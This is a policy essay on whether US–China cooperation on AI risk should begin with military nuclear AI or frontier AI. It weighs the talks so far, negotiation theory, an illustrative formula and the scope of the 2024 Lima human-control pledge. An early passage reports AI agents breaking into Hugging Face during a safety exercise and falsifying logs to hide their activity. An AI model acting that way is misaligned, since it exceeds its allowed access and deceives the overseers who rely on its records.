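# Military nuclear AI or frontier AI as the starting point for US–China cooperation on AI risk

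## The two kinds of talks and the record so far

The United States and China have opened two kinds of talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence. One concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use them. The other concerns the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the possibility that their makers lose control of them. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about those systems and a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents.

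People who want Washington and Beijing to start reducing AI risk with one of the two subjects, nuclear weapons or general-purpose AI systems, usually think success there will make later agreements on the other easier. So someone can welcome the 2024 nuclear declaration and still consider it the wrong place to begin.

### The subjects and the channels

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models from the American company OpenAI. Private companies build most of these systems. A developer can turn such a model into an agent, a program that works on a task over many steps, visiting websites and running code without a person approving each step.

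Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The case that comes up most in the 2026 talks is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The agents clearly acted against their operators' intentions, but it is more arguable that the operators could not reliably correct or stop them. In a CNBC interview reported in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, and said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they chose.

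Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order and carry out nuclear use. It includes the satellites that watch for the heat of a missile launch and the radio link that carries an order to a submarine on patrol. AI could be used at many points, for instance to sort the satellite signals before an officer sees them. Both countries' arsenals are large, and China's is growing. A Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2024) gives the Pentagon's 2023 estimate that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States.

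A single incident could involve both subjects, for example if a runaway AI agent got into a missile-warning network. But they are mostly run by different people. Armed forces run nuclear command and control, while companies run frontier AI, and governments are still working out how much to ask of those companies.

Diplomats also distinguish talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, as when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, experts and former officials, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments. BusinessLIVE reports that in unofficial or semi-official exchanges in 2024, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that China's nuclear policies had not changed, and called Western assessments "exaggerations". Official nuclear arms talks had stalled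 by then, so these exchanges partly filled in for them. There are Track 2 talks on AI too. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, consulted core participants in those talks, among others, for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, its preview of the AI talks due in November 2026.

### Timeline

- May 2024, Geneva. American and Chinese officials held the first formal bilateral talks on AI. Reuters' understanding, in BusinessLIVE, was that they did not touch on nuclear decisions.
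- 16 November 2024, Lima. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the Lima statement.
- May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed to establish a Board of Trade, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) recounts.
- September 2026, Washington. Trump and Xi agreed on continuing talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on the incident channel. They also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
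- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans will always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the date.

The White House refers to the talks that came out of Washington as the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

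The frontier AI talks had begun a few days before the leaders met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. It was the first under those consultations, since the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Officials who mainly handle tariffs are therefore in charge of the frontier AI talks, while the agreement on military crisis communications is in a separate memorandum between the armed forces.

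### Beijing in May, and the weeks after Shenzhen

It is not clear whether Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026. Anews connects that summit with the Board of Trade and does not mention AI. The commerce ministry's use of "first" in September rules out an earlier AI session within the trade consultations, but the two leaders may still have raised the subject in private. Until better evidence turns up, the Beijing meeting should be recorded as a trade summit that led to a new trade body, not as a step in AI diplomacy.

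It is also unclear whether the dialogue has held a working session since Shenzhen, though one was planned. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to handle incidents, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. On 10 November he confirmed that preparations had started, and UDN, a Taiwanese newspaper, wrote that both sides had set the next round for the 27th.

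As far as outsiders could tell, the round did not take place at the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still had a caption listing the next round for November. In early December, the *South China Morning Post* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, and noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue at the Shenzhen summit. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays both observations. The second covers only the summit, so a meeting on the 27th remains possible. But if a session had visibly taken place then, a newspaper writing later and interested in the subject would probably not have called the status unclear. Most likely, the round was either delayed or held quietly, and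 the evidence does not show which.

By comparison, the trade side of the relationship was clearly active. Anews reports that the Board of Trade's agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November and that the commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day.

### Who wants to start where

Cooperation could start with military nuclear AI, frontier AI, both at once, or neither. Most commentators say what they would like to see next in one set of talks without comparing it with the other, so their proposals are weaker evidence of their position than a stated preference would be. VOA, for example, quotes five American analysts on the September agreement, and none of them ranks frontier AI against nuclear weapons.

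The nuclear-first position is that the two governments should first agree on the role of AI in nuclear decisions, then build on that agreement to address frontier AI. Among governments, the Biden administration comes closest to this position. It had pressed Beijing for months to end its long resistance to nuclear arms talks, and a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE described the Lima statement as the first step of its kind between the two countries on nuclear arms and AI together. But the administration fits the position only loosely, because it had opened general AI talks in Geneva six months earlier, and it was unclear at the time of Lima whether further talks would follow.

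Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, leans towards the military side. He wants clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thinks there are too few detailed scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price." However, he is discussing military AI in general, of which nuclear weapons are only one part, and he does not argue that governments should leave frontier AI for later.

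Frontier first has more visible support, at least in the sense that more people have said what its opening agenda should contain:

- Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI, and what each can do at home to reduce them. He called this the "low-hanging fruit" in his remarks to VOA.
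- Abiri, in Caixin, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.
- Yuyuan Tantian would have the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, and then settle rules for reporting incidents.
- Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, likewise wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident, as The Free Press Journal reports.

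Bessent's description of the agenda is close to Abiri's. He told an audience in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested a variant that bypasses the national governments. He told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow, and that California could go first in building trust and rules. Abiri and Yuyuan Tantian make their proposals in their own texts, while Bresnick's and Gong's views come through reporters.

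By late November 2026, the Trump administration was roughly pursuing both subjects at once, whether or not by design. It had a dialogue on advanced AI and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The Chinese side has used language broad enough for either subject. After Shenzhen, its embassy in Washington spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", without limiting this to weapons, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

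Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, offers a more deliberate version. She would have the two governments discuss incidents that include accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, both leaders should hear about it quickly. On this view, the nuclear danger is the most serious item on a frontier AI agenda, so it matters much less which subject the talks start with.

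People who hold the last position, favoring neither starting point, have different reasons, and hardly any of them reject talks outright. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the Washington summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Yet he also said, at a panel covered by VOA, that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the chance of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons or models.

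In September Trump said of America's lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," and ruled out slowing down, CBS News reported. But in November he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to make reining in the frontier laboratories and pausing advanced AI development its top priority, VOA reports. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the Chinese state on AI strategy, takes nearly the opposite view, saying that "Development is paramount." But he told the same Hong Kong forum that cooperation would speed AI progress and that conflict would hurt both countries, according to The Free Press Journal, so his opposition to a slowdown does not rule out talks.

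## What makes one subject a good place to start

Two officials could agree on all the facts and still choose different subjects, because one wants to start with what is easiest and the other with what matters most. The first might choose nuclear weapons because Xi has already agreed to a sentence about them. The second might choose frontier AI because the worst accidents could come from it.

### Four meanings of "entry point"

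When people call a subject a good entry point for talks, they could mean any of these:

- The two governments are more likely to agree on it.
- An agreement on it would do more good by itself, even if nothing followed.
- An agreement on it would do more to raise the chance of later agreements. This is its carry-over.
- Failed talks on it would do less damage.

How easy a subject is depends on how much an agreement would require. A limit on warheads would be far harder to negotiate than a phone line for AI incidents, which the two governments have already agreed to set up. Nuclear weapons otherwise look like the easier subject, since a second text could reuse the words of the Lima statement. On frontier AI, Chinese experts were still asking in late 2026 for a common definition of an accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for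 AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, suggests that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means.

The direct benefit of an agreement depends on what would have happened without it. A promise to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons prevents a catastrophe only if someone would otherwise have let AI launch them. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so even a modest agreement on testing could often change what they do. This favors starting with frontier AI, though someone who considers accidental nuclear war much more likely than loss of control over AI could reasonably start with military nuclear AI.

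Starting with frontier AI would probably help more with a later agreement on frontier AI, since the same officials could keep working on the same problems, but military nuclear AI is probably the more useful start if the goal is to limit nuclear arsenals.

It is harder to say where failure would do less harm. A breakdown in talks on military nuclear AI could convince each military that the other has something to hide, though it might change little, since official nuclear arms talks had already stalled by late 2024. If frontier AI talks failed, people in both countries who want to build faster could say that their government had tried restraint and the other side had refused. If these guesses are right, a cautious person might start with military nuclear AI, while someone who mainly wants a demanding agreement on AI might start with frontier AI.

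### How one agreement could help or hinder the next

An agreement on one subject could make later agreements easier in several ways. Officials who watch the other side keep a promise may trust it more. A working group or hotline set up for one topic can take on another, and its staff will have learned about the technology and got to know their counterparts. Negotiators who have settled on English and Chinese terms for a "serious incident" can use them again. A leader who signed one AI agreement with the rival without losing support at home can sign another more comfortably.

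Some of these benefits would carry over from nuclear weapons to frontier AI more easily than others. Political cover might carry over well, because legislators and voters may not distinguish much between two agreements with China that both mention AI. Trained officials would be hard to transfer, because an officer who has spent a year on the military memorandum on crisis communications would not normally attend the AI dialogue.

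An agreement can also get in the way of the next one, because governments may sign something easy and treat it as a substitute for something hard. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) argues that this happened with the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which permitted underground tests and ended up making them legitimate. Talks on one subject also leave less time for others, since few officials know both AI and China well and presidents meet for only a few hours at a time.

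Finally, governments can stall talks that are going well because of a dispute in other talks. The frontier AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. If the two governments negotiated nuclear AI and frontier AI together, a dispute about missiles could also hold up the incident channel.

### Small steps and trust

The American psychologist Charles Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, describes how a state could start reducing tension without negotiating. It announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other side to respond in a way of its own choosing, and carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be bigger. If it does not, the first state continues for a considerable time with steps of about the same size.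 Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate after a nuclear attack and to meet a conventional one. Osgood called this GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

Osgood would probably have taken steps on both AI subjects rather than choosing one. One of his ten rules is to spread the steps over different spheres of action, so that the state does not weaken itself too much in any one of them and the opponent does not feel pressured in a single area. By that rule, Washington might publish a restriction on AI in its missile-warning systems one month and the results of a safety test on a frontier model the next. His rule that steps should be as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible is harder to follow on either subject, because outsiders cannot readily see what software a command post or a laboratory runs.

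Osgood's main real-world example is the exchange of gestures between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963, though it is doubtful that anyone was deliberately testing his strategy, GRIT. Harvard's Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until many years later. The Quarterly article cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni on why the thaw stalled. The Soviets had begun to offer initiatives of their own, and Washington could not keep answering them without losing control of the pace. Allies also objected, and an election was coming. So small steps can work well enough to create demand for larger ones that the governments do not want to take.

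Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, uses game theory to argue that a state can build trust through a cooperative act if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Otherwise both kinds of state would act alike, and an observer could not tell them apart.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a version of Kydd's model with payoffs, which can show how large a first step should be. In the model, two players meet twice. Each is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type.

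- If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1.
- If a player defects while the other cooperates, it gets 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile.
- If both defect, each gets 0.
- A player of either type that cooperates alone gets −1.

A weight α multiplies the first-round payoffs, so little is at stake in that round when α is small. Each player believes the other is benign with probability t.

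Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, and benign players cooperate again only if both players cooperated the first time. A hostile player could pretend to be benign by cooperating in the first round. This would lower its payoff in that round by α, whatever the other player does, but give it a probability t of winning 2 in the second round by exploiting a benign partner. So it will not pretend if α is greater than 2t.

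A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains α + 2 if the other player is benign and loses α if the other player is hostile. If t is the probability that the other player is benign, the first player is willing to take the risk when t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α. When t is below one half, this requires α to be at most 2t / (1 − 2t).

If t is 0.2, the stakes in the first round have to be between 0.4 and about 0.67 times those in the second. If t is 0.1, they have to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times as large. Below the range, hostile players also cooperate at least some of the time, so cooperation is weak evidence that a player is benign. Above it, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. Kydd shows that a suitable range always exists, however low the trust. But with these payoffs the range gets much narrower as trust falls, so two distrustful governments could easily miss it.

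When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted. But the effects were much smaller than in the model. Benign pairs often competed anyway, and low initial trust did more harm than the model predicted. Because laboratory subjects are not governments, I put more weight on the direction of the results than on their size.

For either AI subject, the test is whether a government that planned to exploit the other would refuse to take part. Such a government could probably sign a general pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, because it would want to keep people in charge of them anyway. If so, neither side learns much from the other's signature. Sharing the details of how a laboratory secures its models would reveal more about a government's intentions, but may be too risky as a first step. In a study of American nuclear safety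 cooperation that Hatz summarizes, Ding concludes that sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. A prompt and honest warning about an accident at one's own laboratory might be a better first step, because it would be embarrassing but would not give away the model.

### Spillover

Cooperation might also spread because one task creates a practical need for another. The political scientist Ernst Haas called this spillover, an idea he developed from the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. For example, a common market in steel is hard to run while each country's railways charge more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, so governments that have agreed on steel end up negotiating about freight. Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009) dates the theory to the late 1950s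 and early 1960s and credits Haas and Leon Lindberg with most of the early work.

Haas also expected people's interests to change over time. He wrote, in a passage Ziegler quotes, that social actors who cannot get what they want will "rethink their values, redefine their interests" and look for new means. Firms and unions that benefited from the first agreement could then press for the next.

European integration seemed to support the theory until the mid-1960s, when French president Charles de Gaulle paralyzed much of the Community's work by boycotting its meetings. Haas himself declared the theory obsolete in the 1970s, although other scholars later revived it. Haas (1961) was already asking in *International Integration* whether the theory applies outside Europe. The United States and China have no common institution with its own powers, and no companies or unions that depend on a joint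 AI agreement, so the part of the theory about changing interests does not help much here.

Spillover through practical need gives a better reason to expect progress within one subject than from one subject to the other. Work on nuclear AI would create a need for work on frontier AI if armed forces built their command systems on general-purpose models, since any rule about those systems would raise the question of how to test the models. If they use separate, specialized software, the need mostly disappears. The links within frontier AI are easier to see. To run an incident channel, officials have to decide what counts as an incident, which takes some agreement on which behaviors are dangerous and then on how developers should look for them.

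### Why easy agreements are weak evidence

Osgood and Haas give reasons to think that cooperation that starts small can grow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give a reason to doubt it. Earlier scholars had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and his co-authors think compliance is high mainly because most treaties ask for only "modest departures" from what states would have done anyway. They call the size of that departure the depth of an agreement.

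Their analogy is a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighboring district, so she decides rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

They also model two states that have tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

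Deep agreements do exist, and Downs and colleagues give the rules on oil tankers as an example. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required separate tanks for ballast water, which took up cargo space and cost money. Compliance was almost perfect. Downs and colleagues attribute much of this to enforcement, because a port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. The change also made violations easier to detect, so the case does not separate the effect of punishment from that of inspection.

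So even if both governments kept to the Lima statement perfectly, that would be little evidence that either would accept, or keep to, limits on training frontier models. An incident channel would be similarly weak evidence if neither side had ever had an awkward reason to use it. Easy agreements may still be useful. Downs and his co-authors accept that cooperation may begin with them, and that it can deepen without much enforcement when technology, prices, domestic politics or ideas change what states want. A frightening AI accident could be such a change, and an existing channel might then be useful even if it had built no trust.

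### A worked example

A rough formula for the value of starting with a subject is:

value of starting = p × (d + c × L)

Here p is the chance that talks produce an agreement, and d is the direct benefit of that agreement. The carry-over, c, is how much the agreement raises the chance of a later, deeper one, and L is the value of that deeper agreement. The units of value are arbitrary, and all the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

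| Starting subject | p | d | c | L | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear AI | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.8 |
| Frontier AI | 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 50 | 4.2 |

The expected value is 0.8 × (1 + 2.5) = 2.8 for nuclear AI and 0.3 × (4 + 10) = 4.2 for frontier AI. Frontier AI comes out ahead even though its talks have a 70% chance of failing. In both cases, most of the value comes from the later agreement.

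The order reverses if the carry-over from nuclear AI is above 0.085 instead of 0.05, a difference of 3.5 percentage points, which is too small for anyone to measure. It also reverses if the chance of a frontier agreement falls below 0.2, or if carry-over from frontier AI falls below about 0.11. Changing L alone never reverses it, because frontier AI is ahead on both p × d and p × c. So with these numbers, two people could disagree widely about the value of a deep agreement and still choose the same starting point, but a small disagreement about carry-over could lead them to choose differently.

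The formula leaves out the harm that failed talks would do. If that harm is f, the formula should also subtract (1 − p) × f. If f is the same for both subjects, frontier AI loses more because talks on it are more likely to fail, and nuclear AI scores higher once f is greater than 2.8. If failure would be much worse on one subject than on the other, that difference could matter more than anything in the table.

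It also treats p, d and c as independent. In practice, negotiators can raise p by asking for less, but Kydd's model and the work on treaty depth both suggest that d and c would then fall. Suppose weakening the frontier agreement raises p to 0.7 but lowers d to 1 and c to 0.05. The value falls from 4.2 to 2.45, even though the talks are more than twice as likely to succeed.

The choice of later agreement matters too. The example gives both subjects the same L, which makes sense if everyone has the same deeper agreement in mind. If that agreement is about frontier AI, starting with frontier AI has an obvious advantage in c. Someone who also hopes for nuclear arms limits would need a second term for them, with its own carry-over. c should include only what the first agreement causes. If Washington and Beijing sign two agreements in a year when relations are good, the good relations may explain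 both. c is negative when an easy first agreement becomes a substitute for a harder later one.

The formula also leaves out time. A frontier AI agreement that takes three years to negotiate may cover systems that developers have already replaced, while a rule about who can order a nuclear launch should stay relevant longer. Governments can also pursue both subjects at once, and the main question is then how much the two sets of talks compete for the same officials. Finally, the formula gives the value to a single observer, but Washington and Beijing would each use their own numbers, and p depends on whether both like the result.

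## What a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons commits a state to

The Lima statement is a single unsigned sentence that appears in the separate accounts the two governments published after Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the verb is "stressed" instead of "affirmed", and the rest of the sentence is the same.

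The two governments are unlikely to have written the same thirteen words independently. When a reporter told Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, he did not deny it. He replied that Washington did not have this agreement at the previous summit, in Woodside, California, and now it did (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

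### The American and Chinese versions

The two accounts differ more in the sentences around the pledge. In both, the leaders want more international cooperation on AI. In the American readout, they also want to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and they agree to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry's English text contains neither point. A Chinese-language dispatch by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua also lacks them, so the translators did not drop them from the English.

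Xi may still have agreed to the sentence on military AI, since governments choose what to put in a readout and his officials may have seen no reason to include it. But an American diplomat who wanted to hold China to prudence in military AI could cite only an American document, while the nuclear sentence also appears in a Chinese one.

The Chinese wording of the pledge is also slightly more ambiguous than the English. It comes at the end of a long sentence about AI governance and could mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should stand by a decision to have humans control the weapons' use. The ministry's English version has the first meaning. The difference has mattered little so far, but it could if lawyers ever tried to turn the sentence into a treaty.

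The pledge itself does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" in any of the three texts, although it appears in a passage about AI and Sullivan presented it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. Taken literally, it applies just as much to a launch system made of seismic sensors and simple relays.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the Chinese readout puts the nuclear line in the last sentence of its main body, and suggested that this might reflect reluctance, since Washington had reportedly been pushing Beijing towards the agreement. The placement is weak evidence of reluctance, because the Chinese text leaves most of what the two presidents agreed on until the end, after several pages of Xi's own positions. The absence of the sentences on AI risk and military AI from the Chinese readout is a better sign that Beijing wanted to commit to as little as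 possible.

### What was new for China

NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a National Public Radio report, said that China made this statement for the first time in Lima. Sullivan claimed that the United States and China had not made it before. Both can be right, because China's participation was new, while the United States had already made a similar promise by itself and with two allies.

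In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A month earlier, in a policy paper on defense AI, Britain had promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, repeated most of the joint wording and applied it to a president's decisions both to start and to stop using nuclear weapons.

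These promises, apart from Britain's own, cover more than the Lima statement, in which the United States and China mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" that decision includes the analyst who tells the president that missiles are coming, and "executing" it includes the crew that launches.

China could have endorsed the wider wording two months before Lima. In September 2024, a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul produced the Blueprint for Action, which used nearly the same phrase about informing and executing. The United States endorsed the document and China did not. At the Lima briefing, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had since changed its position, and how. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and told the press to "fill in the gaps".

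China may have changed its mind in two months. Or it may have disliked the wider wording in both September and November, but been willing to accept a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may also have objected to something else in the Seoul document, which dealt with military AI in general. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure which, so it is risky to treat Lima as proof that American pressure worked. China did publicly accept a narrower promise than the one the United States had already made.

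Asked how imminent a threat the promise addressed, Sullivan said he was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He wanted to reduce a longer-term risk, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". In Downs and colleagues' terms, he was describing a shallow agreement and defending it as something to build on. He added that he was not predicting further steps and had no assurance from the incoming Trump administration that it would carry the agreement forward.

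He also distinguished nuclear risk reduction from arms control. He said arms control is about how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. On his account, the Lima statement belongs to risk reduction, and it does not limit how many warheads each state can build.

### What the sentence covers

A state that makes the human-control pledge promises that people will decide whether it uses nuclear weapons. To see how little of nuclear command and control this covers, it helps to follow an attack from warning to response:

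1. Satellites and radars pick up something that might be a missile.
2. Analysts or software judge what it is and how sure they are.
3. Officers brief the leader and present the possible responses.
4. The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
5. Officers check that the order is genuine and send it out.
6. Crews launch the weapons, which fly to their targets.

The pledge applies to step 4. A state could use AI in every other step and still keep the pledge, unless the AI took over so much of the process that the leader no longer really decided anything.

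A state can keep this pledge and still use AI in nuclear command and control, though people often take the pledge as a ban. Even the wider Seoul wording asked governments to keep humans in control and involved, which they can do while using AI. Yet the same reporter who asked about Seoul described the document from that summit as a deal with "no AI use in nuclear launches". The mistake is easy to make because "humans, not AI, will decide" is a fair summary of the pledge, and "no AI in nuclear systems" sounds like a shorter version of it.

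Someone who mistook the pledge for a ban on AI in nuclear systems would accuse China of breaking it if they learned that Chinese early-warning centers used machine learning to sort satellite images. The accusation would be false, and it could damage talks that were otherwise going well. The same person might also believe that the two governments had dealt with the danger of a faulty AI warning when they had not addressed it.

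The sentence also does not specify who must make the decision, or how close to the launch they must make it. It has no time limit, inspections or penalties. Neither government has attached a definition of "control", which could mean only that a person gives the order, or could also require that the person has enough time and information to refuse. The sentence does not cover AI systems that are not connected to nuclear weapons, so it places no obligations on a company training a frontier model.

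### Four hard cases

Suppose an early-warning radar picks up an object, and AI software classifies it as an incoming warhead. A general tells the president, who decides what to do. The state has kept the pledge because a person made the decision, even though the software supplied the most important information.

How much an alarm should count depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that the software catches 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days, it would raise about one true alarm and ten false ones, so an alarm would mean a real attack only about 9% of the time. A president who had heard only that the system was "99% accurate" might think an attack was almost certain. The Lima statement does not cover that mistake, because a human would be making it.

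The 2022 American wording is stronger on this point. Telling a president that a warhead is coming is clearly critical to informing the decision, so a person also has to be involved in identifying it as a warhead, for example an officer who checks the radar data before the warning reaches the president. If the Pentagon removed that officer, it would break the 2022 pledge but not the one made in Lima.

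Now suppose the warning is real and the president has ten minutes to decide. AI software ranks the possible responses and shows the top three, and the president picks the first. This also keeps the pledge, though less clearly. People under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, a habit known as automation bias, and the software might not have shown "wait for more information" as an option. If "control" requires a real chance to choose otherwise, such a list could take away the president's control even though the president still gives the order. But a violation would be hard to prove, because human advisers also leave options out.

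If the software instead carried out its top option unless the president objected within five minutes, the state would have broken the pledge. The software would launch the weapons even if the president was asleep, confused or cut off and had decided nothing. American law supports this reading. The defense authorization act that Congress passed a month after Lima states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, and staying silent is not a positive action.

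People are most likely to disagree about automatic retaliation. A leader might decide in peacetime that the remaining missiles should launch by themselves if sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil and all contact with the capital is lost. The leader's defenders could argue that a human did make the decision, only earlier, by writing the rule, choosing the conditions and switching the system on.

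This argument would permit too much. A leader could switch on an AI that decided everything about nuclear war and still claim to have kept the pledge, because a human had decided to switch it on. The decision that matters is whether to use nuclear weapons in the situation that has come up, where the sensors may be wrong or the enemy may have surrendered. With a fully automatic system, nobody makes that decision, so the state breaks the pledge even if the system uses no AI.

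The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, for this purpose. By most accounts, if the leadership had switched it on and its sensors had detected an attack, a few officers in a deep bunker could still have decided whether to launch. Such a system keeps the pledge, though only barely, because the pledge does not require the person who decides to be the head of state. Britain's arrangement is easier to judge. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and a human commander opens the letter and acts on it.

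Finally, a state keeps the pledge if a leader orders an attack on a particular port and a nuclear-armed vehicle steers itself there. Russia has been developing such a vehicle, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that could cross an ocean without a crew. A ballistic missile also travels to its target without anyone steering it after launch, and it can't be called back.

The state would break the pledge, however, if it sent the vehicle on patrol with permission to decide for itself when to attack. The cases in between depend on what the vehicle does when it loses contact. People are still in control if it stays quiet or turns back, but if it attacks, it is another automatic retaliation system.

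On the better reading, a state also breaks the pledge if its leader orders one nuclear strike and leaves the vehicle to choose between a naval base and a city. Destroying a city is a different act from destroying a base, so a leader who did not choose between them did not decide what to do. A very literal reading could allow this because the leader decided to use a nuclear weapon and the machine only settled the details. A negotiator who cared about this case should therefore ask for the word "target" in the next text.

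### The United Nations and the military AI summits

In larger groups of states, both governments have supported human control less consistently than they did in Lima.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. More than a hundred states voted for it. The United States voted against it, and China appears to have abstained, though its vote should be checked against the UN's roll call.

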